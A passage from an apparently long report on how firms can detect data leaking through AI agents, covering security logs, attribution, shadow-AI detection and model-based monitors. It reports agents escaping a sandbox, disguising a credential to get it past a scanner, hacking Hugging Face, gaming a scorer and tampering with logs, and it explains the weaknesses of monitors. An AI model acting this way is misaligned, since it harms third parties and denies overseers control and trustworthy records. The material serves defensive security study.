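*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's later experiments on training this kind of behaviour out of older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score too, but did not improve results on separate audits. A buyer who sees a perfect score would therefore need to know how the developer trained the model before treating the score as evidence about other situations.

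### A research result on a public website

By July 2026, OpenAI had reported a real case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It involved an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff gave the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a method that significantly improved the result.

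OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the firm's internal messaging service, but the challenge's rules required participants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the challenge's rules. When its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, blocked the submission, the model spent an hour finding a weakness and then published the method. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

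OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited the method. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same challenge, also found the submission and used its ideas.

This meets the definition of exfiltration, although a training trick for a public contest is much less sensitive than customer records. The cause is harder to classify. The GitHub instruction came from material the agent read, as in a prompt injection, but its writers meant no harm. The model followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions, which could be a mistake. But breaking out of the sandbox to follow it was a misaligned action, because OpenAI had built the sandbox to prevent that.

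OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed the behaviour, and the company noticed it because it was monitoring a limited deployment. In another case, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and disguised a credential to get it past a scanner. OpenAI suspended access to the model, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and later restored limited access.

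### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents also caused the most serious incident of the year. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and had cut the agents off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software, and used the server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

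Some of the agents suspected that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material relevant to their tasks. They collected login tokens that its users had accidentally made public, and used them with previously unknown flaws in its systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, where anyone could have read them.

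*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a group of AI agents that had coordinated over several days. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents used a message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

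This changed the first explanation of the motive, that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. According to OpenAI, most already had an answer. They had read a public description of the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so continuing the intrusion could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training that had rewarded cheating, and to tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also adopted one another's goals. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the group continued.

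For Hugging Face, this was an attack from outside. It had never given OpenAI's test agents access, so its insider-threat staff would have had no reason to watch them. A breach that Spain's data protection agency was investigating in September was also an outside attack. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reports that an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Such attacks matter to anyone who defends a network, but they are weak evidence of how often a firm's own agents leak its data.

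### Secrets taken from OpenAI itself

Part of the July incident was insider exfiltration in the ordinary sense, and it took place on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the software server, and they used it for purposes nobody had approved. In one run they read a secret signing key, with which they could forge an administrator's login, and copied it to an outside site.

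On 19 July, agents in later runs gained administrator access to a group of research computers and reached secrets stored there. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code. Retrieving the code was a misuse of access even if it never left OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report treats these events separately from the Hugging Face attack because they did not contribute to it.

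OpenAI had several chances to notice that agents were working together, but none led the people in charge of the response to realise it. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that someone had taken it over. They repaired it, and testing resumed two days later.

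Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion, when a new alarm flagged unusual activity on its systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) took this delay as evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. Staff had seen important parts of the activity through earlier alarms but had not recognised them, which suggests that interpretation failed as well as detection.

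OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. It stopped training and running the main model involved, locked away the copies and restricted its research systems' internet access. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards.

The conditions were unusual because the agents were skilled at hacking, their task was to hack, and some of their safeguards were off. OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have classified the activity as unsafe. An agent that prepares sales reports also has much less reason to attack a server. But some of the behaviour started well before anybody asked the agents to exploit anything. They began leaving messages for one another in May, during training on tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet.

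### How common are agent leaks?

Nobody knows whether AI agents have taken data out of organisations, although a few counts give partial information. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents over five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions, raised an alarm of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff deliberately provoking the agents. The alarms cover many kinds of misaligned behaviour, so alarms about leaks would be rarer still. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as sustained scheming.

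A count of zero leaves some room for rare events. If a monitor catches everything and finds nothing in n independent sessions, a common statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. For ten million sessions, that is 3 in ten million. If the monitor catches only a share d of the events, the limit becomes:

3 / (n × d)

If a monitor catches one event in ten, the limit rises to 3 in a million. The rule also assumes that sessions do not influence one another, but the July agents did, so a long quiet period can end with hundreds of agents misbehaving in the same week.

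The share d is hard to estimate. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents* called this a low bar, because it does not show how well the monitor would detect an agent that was trying to evade it. Another replied that a model would first have to plan the evasion, and that the monitor could probably detect those plans in the model's written reasoning. This reply is reasonable for current models that scheme on their own, but it does not cover honest mistakes, which involve no plan to detect.

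Other counts are broader. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data-security products, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, including harm to working systems as well as leaks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. Neither count comes with the total number of agent sessions, so we can't calculate a rate from either.

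The public cases are also a skewed sample, as CERT's court cases are for employees. AI companies keep detailed records of what their agents do, employ people to study them and sometimes publish the results. An ordinary firm might treat an agent's leak as an employee's error, or never notice it. This skews the apparent mix of causes as well as the number of known cases. Misaligned actions may be prominent in the record mainly because the companies best equipped to find them are looking for them.

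Suppose firms confirmed 20 leaks by their agents in a year. The true number would be about 40 if they detected half of all leaks, but about 2,000 if they detected one in a hundred. The published evidence does not favour either figure, though it suggests that deliberate leaks by misaligned agents are rare per session of ordinary work, at least at the one company that has published a large count. There is no comparable count of leaks caused by mistakes or planted instructions, which seem more likely to affect an ordinary firm.

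METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. That would give better figures on incidents at AI companies, but the firms that buy their agents would still have to count their own leaks.

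## Why do existing security tools miss data leaving through an agent?

A firm's security tools usually record an agent's actions, but they scatter the evidence over several logs, attribute the actions to an employee and omit the request that prompted them. Theft is also hard for these tools to detect because an agent's normal work involves reading large amounts of data, rewriting it and sending it to an outside company. Some agents also run without the security team's knowledge.

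### One task in four sets of logs

In the earlier example, an account manager asks an agent for a report on one customer. If the agent instead runs on the account manager's laptop, four kinds of log cover its work. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records programs, files and connections on the laptop. A proxy records traffic to the internet. The identity system records logins. Cloud services record what each account does in the customer database and the mail they host.

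The task starts with a typed request. The EDR log shows that the agent program is running, the proxy log shows an encrypted connection to the model provider, and the identity log may contain only that morning's login. None of these logs contains the wording of the request. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber built to monitor its staff's AI agents. One reason the paper gives for building it is that EDR software records that an agent wrote a file, but not the prompt that led to it or the tools the agent called.

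The agent then opens 4,000 customer records. The database log lists these reads under the account manager's name. The identity log shows no new login if the agent reuses an open session, and the EDR log may show only a connection to the database.

To write the report, the agent sends the records to the model. Most models run on the provider's servers, so customer data leaves the firm before the agent sends any email. The proxy log shows the destination and volume, but shows the content only if the firm decrypts this traffic. The log has no entry if the account manager is working from home and the laptop bypasses the proxy.

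When the answer comes back, the agent saves a two-page report. The EDR log shows the file's name and the program that wrote it, but doesn't link the report to the 4,000 records.

Finally, the agent emails the report. The mail log records the account manager as the sender, along with the recipient, the time and the attachment. It doesn't show whether the recipient's address came from the account manager, the customer's file or a planted instruction.

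How much evidence an agent leaves depends on the product. An agent that runs in a provider's cloud leaves less evidence on the laptop, while an assistant built into the firm's office software may leave more. According to Microsoft, the audit record of a Copilot conversation lists the user, the time, the place and the files Copilot opened.

### Attributing an action to a person and a task

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent acts with delegated credentials, none of the later logs identify it. If an agent sent an email with an account manager's credentials, an investigation would start with the account manager.

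The name in the log can also belong to someone who had no part in the task. Employees can build their own agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and Microsoft's security researchers list ten mistakes they have found in such agents. One is running the agent on its maker's login, which gives everyone who uses it the maker's access. A salesperson's request could then appear in the logs as the work of a colleague in customer support who built the agent months earlier.

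Requests for data are harder to trace to their source when agents pass work to one another. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses an outside add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log records B's request but not that A started the task.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, an identity-software company, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. The paper infers that about three-quarters of deployments lack this ability. This overstates the finding, because the remaining organisations could include some that can trace their agents everywhere except in one old system.

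Even a log that names the agent may not show which task an action belonged to. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives an example in which one agent works on two requests at once. The logs show it reading files, reading a chat channel and posting a message, and at least two ways of dividing these actions between the requests fit the logs equally well. The paper proves that nobody can recover the true division from the logs alone if they do not record a task for each action, because moving an action from one task to the other would leave the logs unchanged.

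In practice, times and file names often allow a good guess at which actions belong to the same task. Mishra and Sharad tested such guesses in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Grouping actions by trace identifiers, the labels that some software attaches to the steps of one operation, recovered a median of 6 per cent of a task's actions when agents read from several tools in parallel, and 4 per cent when they retried failed steps. A method that also used times, users and tools recovered every action of the typical task, but over 1,000 different groupings still fitted the logs. Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, and they chose settings that would strain the older methods. Their results therefore show how the guessing fails but don't measure how often it fails at a real firm.

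### Work that resembles theft

An agent that opens 4,000 customer records in ten minutes may only be checking which contracts expire this month. A volume limit low enough to catch theft would also flag this work.

Some signs do distinguish an agent from a person. DTEX's *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration* lists bursts of new processes, network traffic at regular intervals and activity without the usual signals of a human user. These signs help an analyst work out that software made the 4,000 requests, but not whether it was leaking data, because agents produce them either way.

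Rewriting causes a different problem for DLP tools, which recognise a document by its wording. Suppose an agent writes a one-page summary of the design specification that yields 400 hashes. If the summary keeps one product description word for word, it might share 8 hashes with the original, or 2 per cent. A rule with a 10 per cent threshold would let it through, although the page could contain every dimension a competitor wants. Lowering the threshold to 1 per cent would catch the summary, but also every email that quotes the product description. If the agent also translates the summary, none of the hashes will match.

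Data with a fixed format is easier to catch. Uber put a filter in front of two coding agents to search employees' prompts for passwords and access keys before the prompts left the laptop. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real, though this doesn't count any that the filter missed. Li and colleagues say such simple checks fail when detection depends on what a tool does or what the firm's policy allows.

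Uber built the filter because credentials were already leaking through tools it had approved. Its monitoring had found hundreds of credentials, in 26 categories, that had accidentally left the company's network. Staff had too many alerts to review by hand, and the credential had often left before the alert appeared. Employees may have typed some of these credentials into prompts themselves, but this is still rare evidence of confirmed leaks at a firm whose main business is not developing AI models.

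Blocking the destination would not have helped, because a firm that uses an agent has to let it contact its provider. The same is true of the agent's mail service. A network rule can allow an agent to reach a service, but *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* argues that the important question is usually what the agent does there, such as whom it emails or which class of record it reads. Microsoft's researchers see a particular risk in agents that choose an email's recipient and content while they work, because a planted instruction could then influence both.

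### Missing prompts and reasoning

An analyst who had the account manager's request could compare it with the 4,000 records and the outside address. Monitoring tools tend to cover only one side of that comparison, according to *AgentSight* (2025). Developer tools record prompts and responses but miss actions outside the agent's own program. System-monitoring tools record those actions but not their purpose.

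The evidence a firm has about Claude Cowork, the office agent in DTEX's simulations, depends heavily on the firm's settings. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that a firm receives no activity events until an administrator enters an address to send them to. Even then, current versions leave out the text of prompts, Claude's responses and the inputs to tools unless the firm turns on content capture. With the default setting, a firm would learn that the agent had used a tool, but not the address of anyone it sent data to. Content capture also does not apply to sessions started on the web or in the phone app, or to scheduled tasks that run in the cloud.

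Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a test version that also gives firms with an Enterprise plan transcripts of prompts, responses and tool calls. It excludes some ways of using Claude, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. In a training course, Anthropic warns administrators to turn on record-keeping before staff get access, because they cannot add the missing records later. Anthropic's ordinary audit logs identify each chat but omit its title and content.

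Microsoft's products have similar gaps. For agents built in Copilot Studio, the audit log contains only an identifier for the transcript, and a separate tool may be able to retrieve the text. Firms have to turn on and pay for logging of other companies' AI applications, and Microsoft keeps those logs for 180 days. That is long enough for the 90-day review CERT recommends when an employee leaves, but not for investigating a leak discovered a year later.

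There are good reasons to leave content out of logs. Prompts and tool inputs contain personal data and sometimes passwords, so a complete log would be valuable to an attacker. Uber collects prompts and reasoning from the agents its staff use, removes secrets from the stored copies where it can, and lets only security staff see them. Legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before Uber deployed it.

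If an agent causes harm at another organisation, the evidence may also be split between two companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses the July break-in as its example. Hugging Face had records of the intruders' actions but could not link them to a model or session. OpenAI had detailed session records, but it could not have known from an outside report which of its many sessions to examine.

### Baselines that keep moving

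An uneven workload makes an agent's baseline a poor guide. Suppose that on 18 of the past 20 working days an agent opened 50 records, and on the other two it opened 5,000 for a review of all customers. The average is 545 records a day and the standard deviation is about 1,485. If the agent opens 3,000 records today for a thief, the deviation score is:

z = (3,000 − 545) / 1,485 ≈ 1.7

The engineer who downloaded 400 files scored 18. The agent's theft is much larger but gets a very low score, because two days of legitimate work have widened the agent's baseline.

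The tool could look at the order of an agent's actions instead of counting them. But Mishra and Sharad point out that an agent may use different tools in a different order each time it receives the same request, and may go back and try again when a step fails. Harmless runs therefore vary a lot too.

Comparing employees with their peers helps detect unusual activity, but this works poorly for agents that are copies of one another. If a new version of the model checks its answers by reading every record twice, all the copies' read counts double on the same morning. Analysts can tolerate the alarms or start a new baseline, but any leak during the baseline's first weeks becomes part of what the tool treats as normal. Keeping a separate baseline for each model version and set of tools avoids mixing data from different setups, but leaves little history in each baseline.

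Microsoft has begun to mark agents' logins in its sign-in logs, but with new values that existing monitoring rules and alerts do not recognise. A firm that does not update its rules could collect the right evidence and never get an alert from it.

These problems vary by agent. One that processes invoices every night with the same three tools may behave more predictably than any employee, so an unexpected email from it would be a strong warning sign. The problems are worst for general office assistants, which also tend to have the widest access.

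### Agents the firm does not know about

Security staff cannot check an agent's logs if they do not know the agent exists. Shadow AI means AI tools and agents that staff use without the organisation's approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78 per cent of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. It also cites a 2025 global study in which 44 per cent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

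Those surveys mostly concern chatbots. The figures for agents come from Snyk, which sells security software. It found that about half of the developers in nearly 10,000 environments had installed at least one connector that lets agents use outside tools. It also estimated that security teams knew of roughly a third of their organisation's AI. Snyk studied its own customers, so other firms may differ.

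Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make the problem grow faster, because they write scripts and set up automations that nobody has approved, and some of those can create more. They express this as:

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

X is the number of unapproved items in month t, and A is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of these employees adds ρ items a month, and the firm removes a share δ of all items each month. A share φ of the items can act on their own, and each of those creates σ new items a month. If σφ is greater than δ, X grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

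If σφ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, for example, the existing stock grows by 5 per cent a month. If the firm instead finds and removes 15 per cent a month, the total levels off. Canale and Soulis invented these values and know of no measurement of σ. The equation helps explain why a firm would want to find its agents, but it does not show that any firm has passed the threshold.

### The behavioural twin

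To find unknown agents, a security team might look for programs that keep a connection to an outside service and run commands on the laptop, as agents typically do. Canale and Soulis argue that this cannot work alone, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that has nothing to do with AI. If a detector uses only behaviour and can observe no difference between the two, it must give both the same answer, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin.

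One alternative, Agent Detector, is a free Windows program. It first identifies the service at the other end of a connection by comparing recent address lookups and known address ranges with a list of 184 entries for AI services. It then checks whether the connected program runs commands, and looks for installed AI tools and their settings. It doesn't read prompts or files, or block anything. If it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice about the firm's policy.

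Canale and Soulis tested it on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components, such as a connector running alone, and 9 harmless workloads. Of the harmless workloads, three were twins of the agents, five were ordinary programming jobs, and one repeated a routine command with an AI-related setting switched on. The synthetic agents ran harmless commands while contacting AI services with invalid keys, so no model answered them.

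They ran everything five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. They compared Agent Detector with a list of known program names and two rules based on behaviour. One rule covered only programs that run scripts, such as Python, and the other covered any program. With an ordinary user's rights, the majority results were:

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other harmless workloads flagged (of 6) |
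|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, script-running programs | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The list of names found nothing because the synthetic agents were home-made and had no product names. The other harmless workload that both behaviour rules flagged was a routine software installation, so false alarms can occur without a workload specially built to resemble an agent. With administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents. It also found all three AI components.

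The program had a perfect score, but it found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. Canale and Soulis had corrected it after earlier versions wrongly flagged one harmless workload and missed four agents, so those five cases no longer test it fairly. Because there were so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of its alarms that are correct extends down to 74 per cent and overlaps with the intervals for the behaviour rules.

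Timing is a more serious limit. In the main test, Agent Detector scanned the laptop seconds after each agent started, but in normal use it scans once an hour. When Canale and Soulis scanned an intermittent agent at 40 random moments, the detector reported it 15 times. For AI services that share their internet addresses with other websites, the detector depends on a record of recent lookups that Windows soon deletes. After five minutes, it could no longer identify any of those connections, although they were still open. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

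In its own tests, DTEX found that its sensor cannot observe activity inside a container, a package that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. However, the software that manages the container often leaves clear traces on the laptop. DTEX reports that an agent installed directly on the laptop can be harder to follow, because it may run as a single long-running process that starts few others.

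The twin argument is true by definition for exact twins, but it doesn't rule out better behaviour rules. The two rules tested used only each process's connections and the programs it started. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that real agents may also differ from other software in the timing and size of their network traffic, but they did not test rules based on those differences.

They also did not test whether any detector can find a leak. If Agent Detector reports that a coding agent is active, the firm knows whom to ask about it, but not what the agent has read or sent. Identifying the AI service doesn't reveal that either. An agent that emails a report to the customer and one that emails it to a stranger can be the same program, using the same AI service and the same employee's login. The two cases differ only in the request, the data and the recipient.

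### What better logging would fix

Many of these gaps come from how firms keep records, and better records could close them. For example, firms could give each agent its own identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes access tokens that name both the person who authorised an action and the agent that carried it out. The database log would then show that an agent had opened the 4,000 records on the account manager's behalf. Some products already record the agent's identity. Red Canary, a security company, examines a Microsoft log entry for a suspicious email that an agent sent to an outside address on a user's behalf. The entry includes the agent's own identifier.

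Firms can also record every tool call and link it to the request that prompted it. Anthropic attaches a shared identifier to all the Cowork events that follow from one prompt. But that identifier covers only Cowork's own events, and the account manager's task also left entries in the database and mail logs. Mishra and Sharad therefore propose a gateway that every tool call passes through. The gateway adds a task identifier to each call and keeps the link when one agent hands work to another.

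The logs would also need a common format. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for collecting records from software, can carry a task identifier but does not define one. OCSF, a shared format for security logs, makes this information optional. Mishra and Sharad would sort actions into four basic types (read, write, share and invoke) and mark whether data went outside. An analyst could then look up everything a task had shared externally. By their count, a search for a sequence of actions that looks like exfiltration would take 2 or 3 operations instead of 8 to 14.

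The extra records added little overhead in a small trial, at 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds for 95 per cent of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead at a large firm. By design, their method assigns every action that goes through the gateway to the right task. An unapproved agent on someone's laptop would not use the gateway, so better logging leaves most of the shadow AI problem unsolved.

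Better attribution does not show whether anyone intended the action. If the agent emails a file, the log will correctly link the email to the account manager's task whether the agent followed a planted instruction, the agent made a mistake, or the account manager is stealing. Mishra and Sharad accept this limit and leave questions of intent to other tools.

A log is also only as reliable as the system that writes it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* criticises records that the same party writes, stores and displays, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in July. A gateway outside the agent's control reduces this risk, but a firm that reviews the records the next day will still find the leak after the data has gone.

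Rewriting remains a problem even with complete logs. The firm could see that the account manager asked about one customer, that the agent opened 4,000 records and that it sent a two-page report to an outside address. To decide whether this was a leak, someone would still have to read the report, work out whether it contained other customers' data and check who owned the address. An analyst could do that for one email, but Uber's staff alone run more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

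## Can one AI model detect that another is leaking data?

At least in tests, a language model can recognise many leaks by reading another model's activity record. In one experiment, a monitor caught all 100 attempts at exfiltration, but researchers had made up those attempts, and the monitor also flagged about one in nine harmless messages. OpenAI uses such monitors on its own agents and has caught real misbehaviour with them, but it has also missed some.

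### What the monitor reads

A model-based monitor is a language model that judges whether an agent's activity breaks the firm's rules. Its instructions describe what the firm allows, and the firm's software copies the activity record into the monitor's input. The monitor returns a score, often with a short explanation that an analyst can check.

A monitor's designer has to decide how much of the agent's record to give it. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes the monitor as receiving each tool's name and arguments, which are the details the agent fills in, such as an email's recipient and text. It does not receive what the tools return, so it never reads an instruction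 planted in a document the agent opened.

Withholding what the agent reads protects the monitor from planted text but also hides useful evidence. Suppose an account manager asks an agent to send a report to a customer's finance department, and the agent looks up the address in the customer's file. The monitor sees an outside address that the request did not mention. It cannot tell whether the address came from the file or from planted text, because it sees neither.

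AlignmentCheck's question of whether the agent is following the user's request works for planted instructions and misaligned actions, because in both cases the agent departs from that request. It works badly for dishonest employees and accidental leaks, so the monitor also needs questions about the employee's job and what the task required. A firm can give one model all of these questions, but scoring each answer separately makes it easier to see which kind of leak the monitor misses.

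*What Standard Evaluations Hide* also covers detectors that ignore content. One counts how often an agent calls each tool that appeared in the detector's training data. If all of an agent's tools are new, every count is zero whether or not the agent is leaking data. A language model can at least read a new tool's name and arguments.

### Scores, thresholds and timing

The monitor might give scores from 0 to 100, and the firm might send a session to a human reviewer at 50 and block the action at 80. A lower threshold catches more leaks but also flags more harmless work. To choose a threshold, the firm can run the monitor on records of harmless work and find the score that only 1 per cent of them reach. It then runs the monitor on test leaks and measures the share that reach the same score. That share is the detection rate at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, which allows a fair comparison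 between monitors.

A monitor that checks a tool call before it runs makes the agent wait. If an agent makes 200 calls during a task and each check takes two seconds, checking every call adds almost seven minutes. If only three of the calls send an email or upload a file, the firm can check those three before they run, which adds six seconds, and review the others later. The monitor still needs the record of earlier calls, because it shows where the data being sent came from.

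A monitor that runs after a session ends can review the whole session without slowing the agent down, but it cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed tool use and reasoning after each session ended and sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

By July, OpenAI had added a monitor that reads its long-running model's sessions as they unfold. It can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This works when the user is honest, but an employee who had told the model to take the data would also let it continue. A firm that wants to catch such employees has to alert someone else.

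OpenAI built this monitor because each step in a session can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) applies the same reasoning to passwords and access keys. An agent may reveal a secret over several turns of a conversation, and a monitor that scores each turn separately can miss it. The paper's prototype therefore tracks the leakage across the whole conversation. In its simplest form, such a monitor keeps a running total:

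Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + cₜ

Here cₜ is the amount of secret material in turn t, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total L passes a limit. The evaluation used only a small synthetic benchmark, so it shows that the idea can work but gives little evidence of how often it would work at a firm.

### One export, four verdicts

Suppose an agent exports 4,000 customer records to a spreadsheet and emails it to an outside address. The scores below are invented, but they show how the verdict changes as the monitor learns more:

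| What the monitor knows | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The tool calls only | 60 | Human review |
| The request was for the full customer list for the yearly audit, and the address belongs to the firm's auditor | 5 | Allow |
| The request was for a report on one customer, and the address belongs to nobody the firm deals with | 95 | Block |
| The request was for the full customer list, and the address is the account manager's private mailbox | 90 | Block |

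The tool calls are the same in every row, so a monitor that sees only those calls has to give the audit and both leaks the same score, and no threshold can separate them. A threshold of 50 flags all three, including the harmless audit, while a threshold of 70 misses both leaks.

The monitor can't identify a leak from the request alone either, because the account manager asked for the full list both for the audit and for the private mailbox. Only the recipient differs, so the monitor has to check the recipient's identity in a supplier register, the customer database or personnel records. If it relies on the agent's description instead, a planted instruction could supply a false one.

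*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that ordinary AI use and deliberate leaks now send data out of a firm by the same route. It cites Cyberhaven, which sells data-security software and found that 34.8 per cent of the data 7 million workers gave to AI tools was sensitive. Sensitive content sent to an AI service is therefore a weak sign of theft unless the monitor also has information about why it was sent.

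### Detection rates in tests

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a test on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. The monitor was Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model that ran locally. It caught 419 of the attacks, or 83.8 per cent, and wrongly flagged 57 of the harmless messages, or 11.4 per cent. Its detection rate depended heavily on the type of attack:

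| Type | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Tool abuse | 47 of 50 | 94% |
| Identity attacks | 44 of 50 | 88% |
| Prompt injection | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 68 of 100 | 68% |

The monitor caught all 100 exfiltration attempts, which is encouraging, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 3 per cent even if the attempts were independent. They may not be, because the paper's confidence intervals use a method meant for groups of related cases. In that case, the true miss rate could be higher. The 40 prompt injections the monitor missed would matter less at a firm if it caught the outgoing data when an agent followed one.

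When the monitor ran on Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it flagged 2.2 per cent of the harmless messages but caught only 43.4 per cent of the attacks. Qwen3 may have a higher threshold for raising an alarm, so these figures do not prove that it is worse at telling attacks from harmless messages. A fair comparison would set both models to the same false-positive rate.

Half of the messages in this test were attacks, while nearly everything an agent does at a firm is harmless. This difference does not affect the detection rate or the false-positive rate, but it does raise precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Gemma 4's precision was 88 per cent in the test and would be much lower in use.

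A monitor may also do well only on the kind of data its developers used. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* tests AlignmentCheck on two benchmarks that were not used to train it, AgentDojo and AgentDrift. AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions. AgentDrift's records came from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The paper bases its main claims about the monitor on AgentDojo because one version of the monitor may be familiar with records from that Llama model.

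*Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* trained Qwen3.5-27B to detect scheming from an agent's outward behaviour. The trained model did better than three small commercial models that had only been given instructions, and better than Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that a firm may not need the most expensive model as its monitor. But Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and detecting scheming is different from detecting data leaks, many of which involve no deceit.

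OpenAI and Anthropic also test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are records written or generated to contain harmful actions. These let developers test rare and dangerous behaviour safely. But an invented leak may be more obvious than a real one, with a clear motive and few irrelevant steps around it. Replaying real incidents avoids some of this problem, but few organisations have recorded enough of them.

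### Language models that read employees' logs

Researchers used neural networks on computer logs long before today's agents existed. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace this work back to at least 2017. Such a network can learn the usual order of log entries and estimate the probability p of the next one. It then scores how surprising the entry was:

surprise = −log₂ p

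An event with a probability of one in two scores 1, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10. This is a form of behaviour analytics that takes better account of the order of events. Like other behaviour analytics, it also gives high scores to unusual but legitimate activity, such as an engineer copying a project to a new laptop.

In the earlier example of the engineer who resigned, the analyst had to search project plans and help-desk tickets for signs of a handover without alerting the manager. A language model could do some of this work by reading hundreds of these documents and listing the ones that might explain the downloads. However, an employee leaves no written reasoning and usually no request, so the model would have less evidence of purpose than it has for an agent.

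Evidence for this use is also harder to gather because firms rarely release logs of real thefts. CERT publishes simulated logs for researchers instead. A model that scores well on these can recognise the patterns their designers included, but those patterns may differ from how employees actually steal.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

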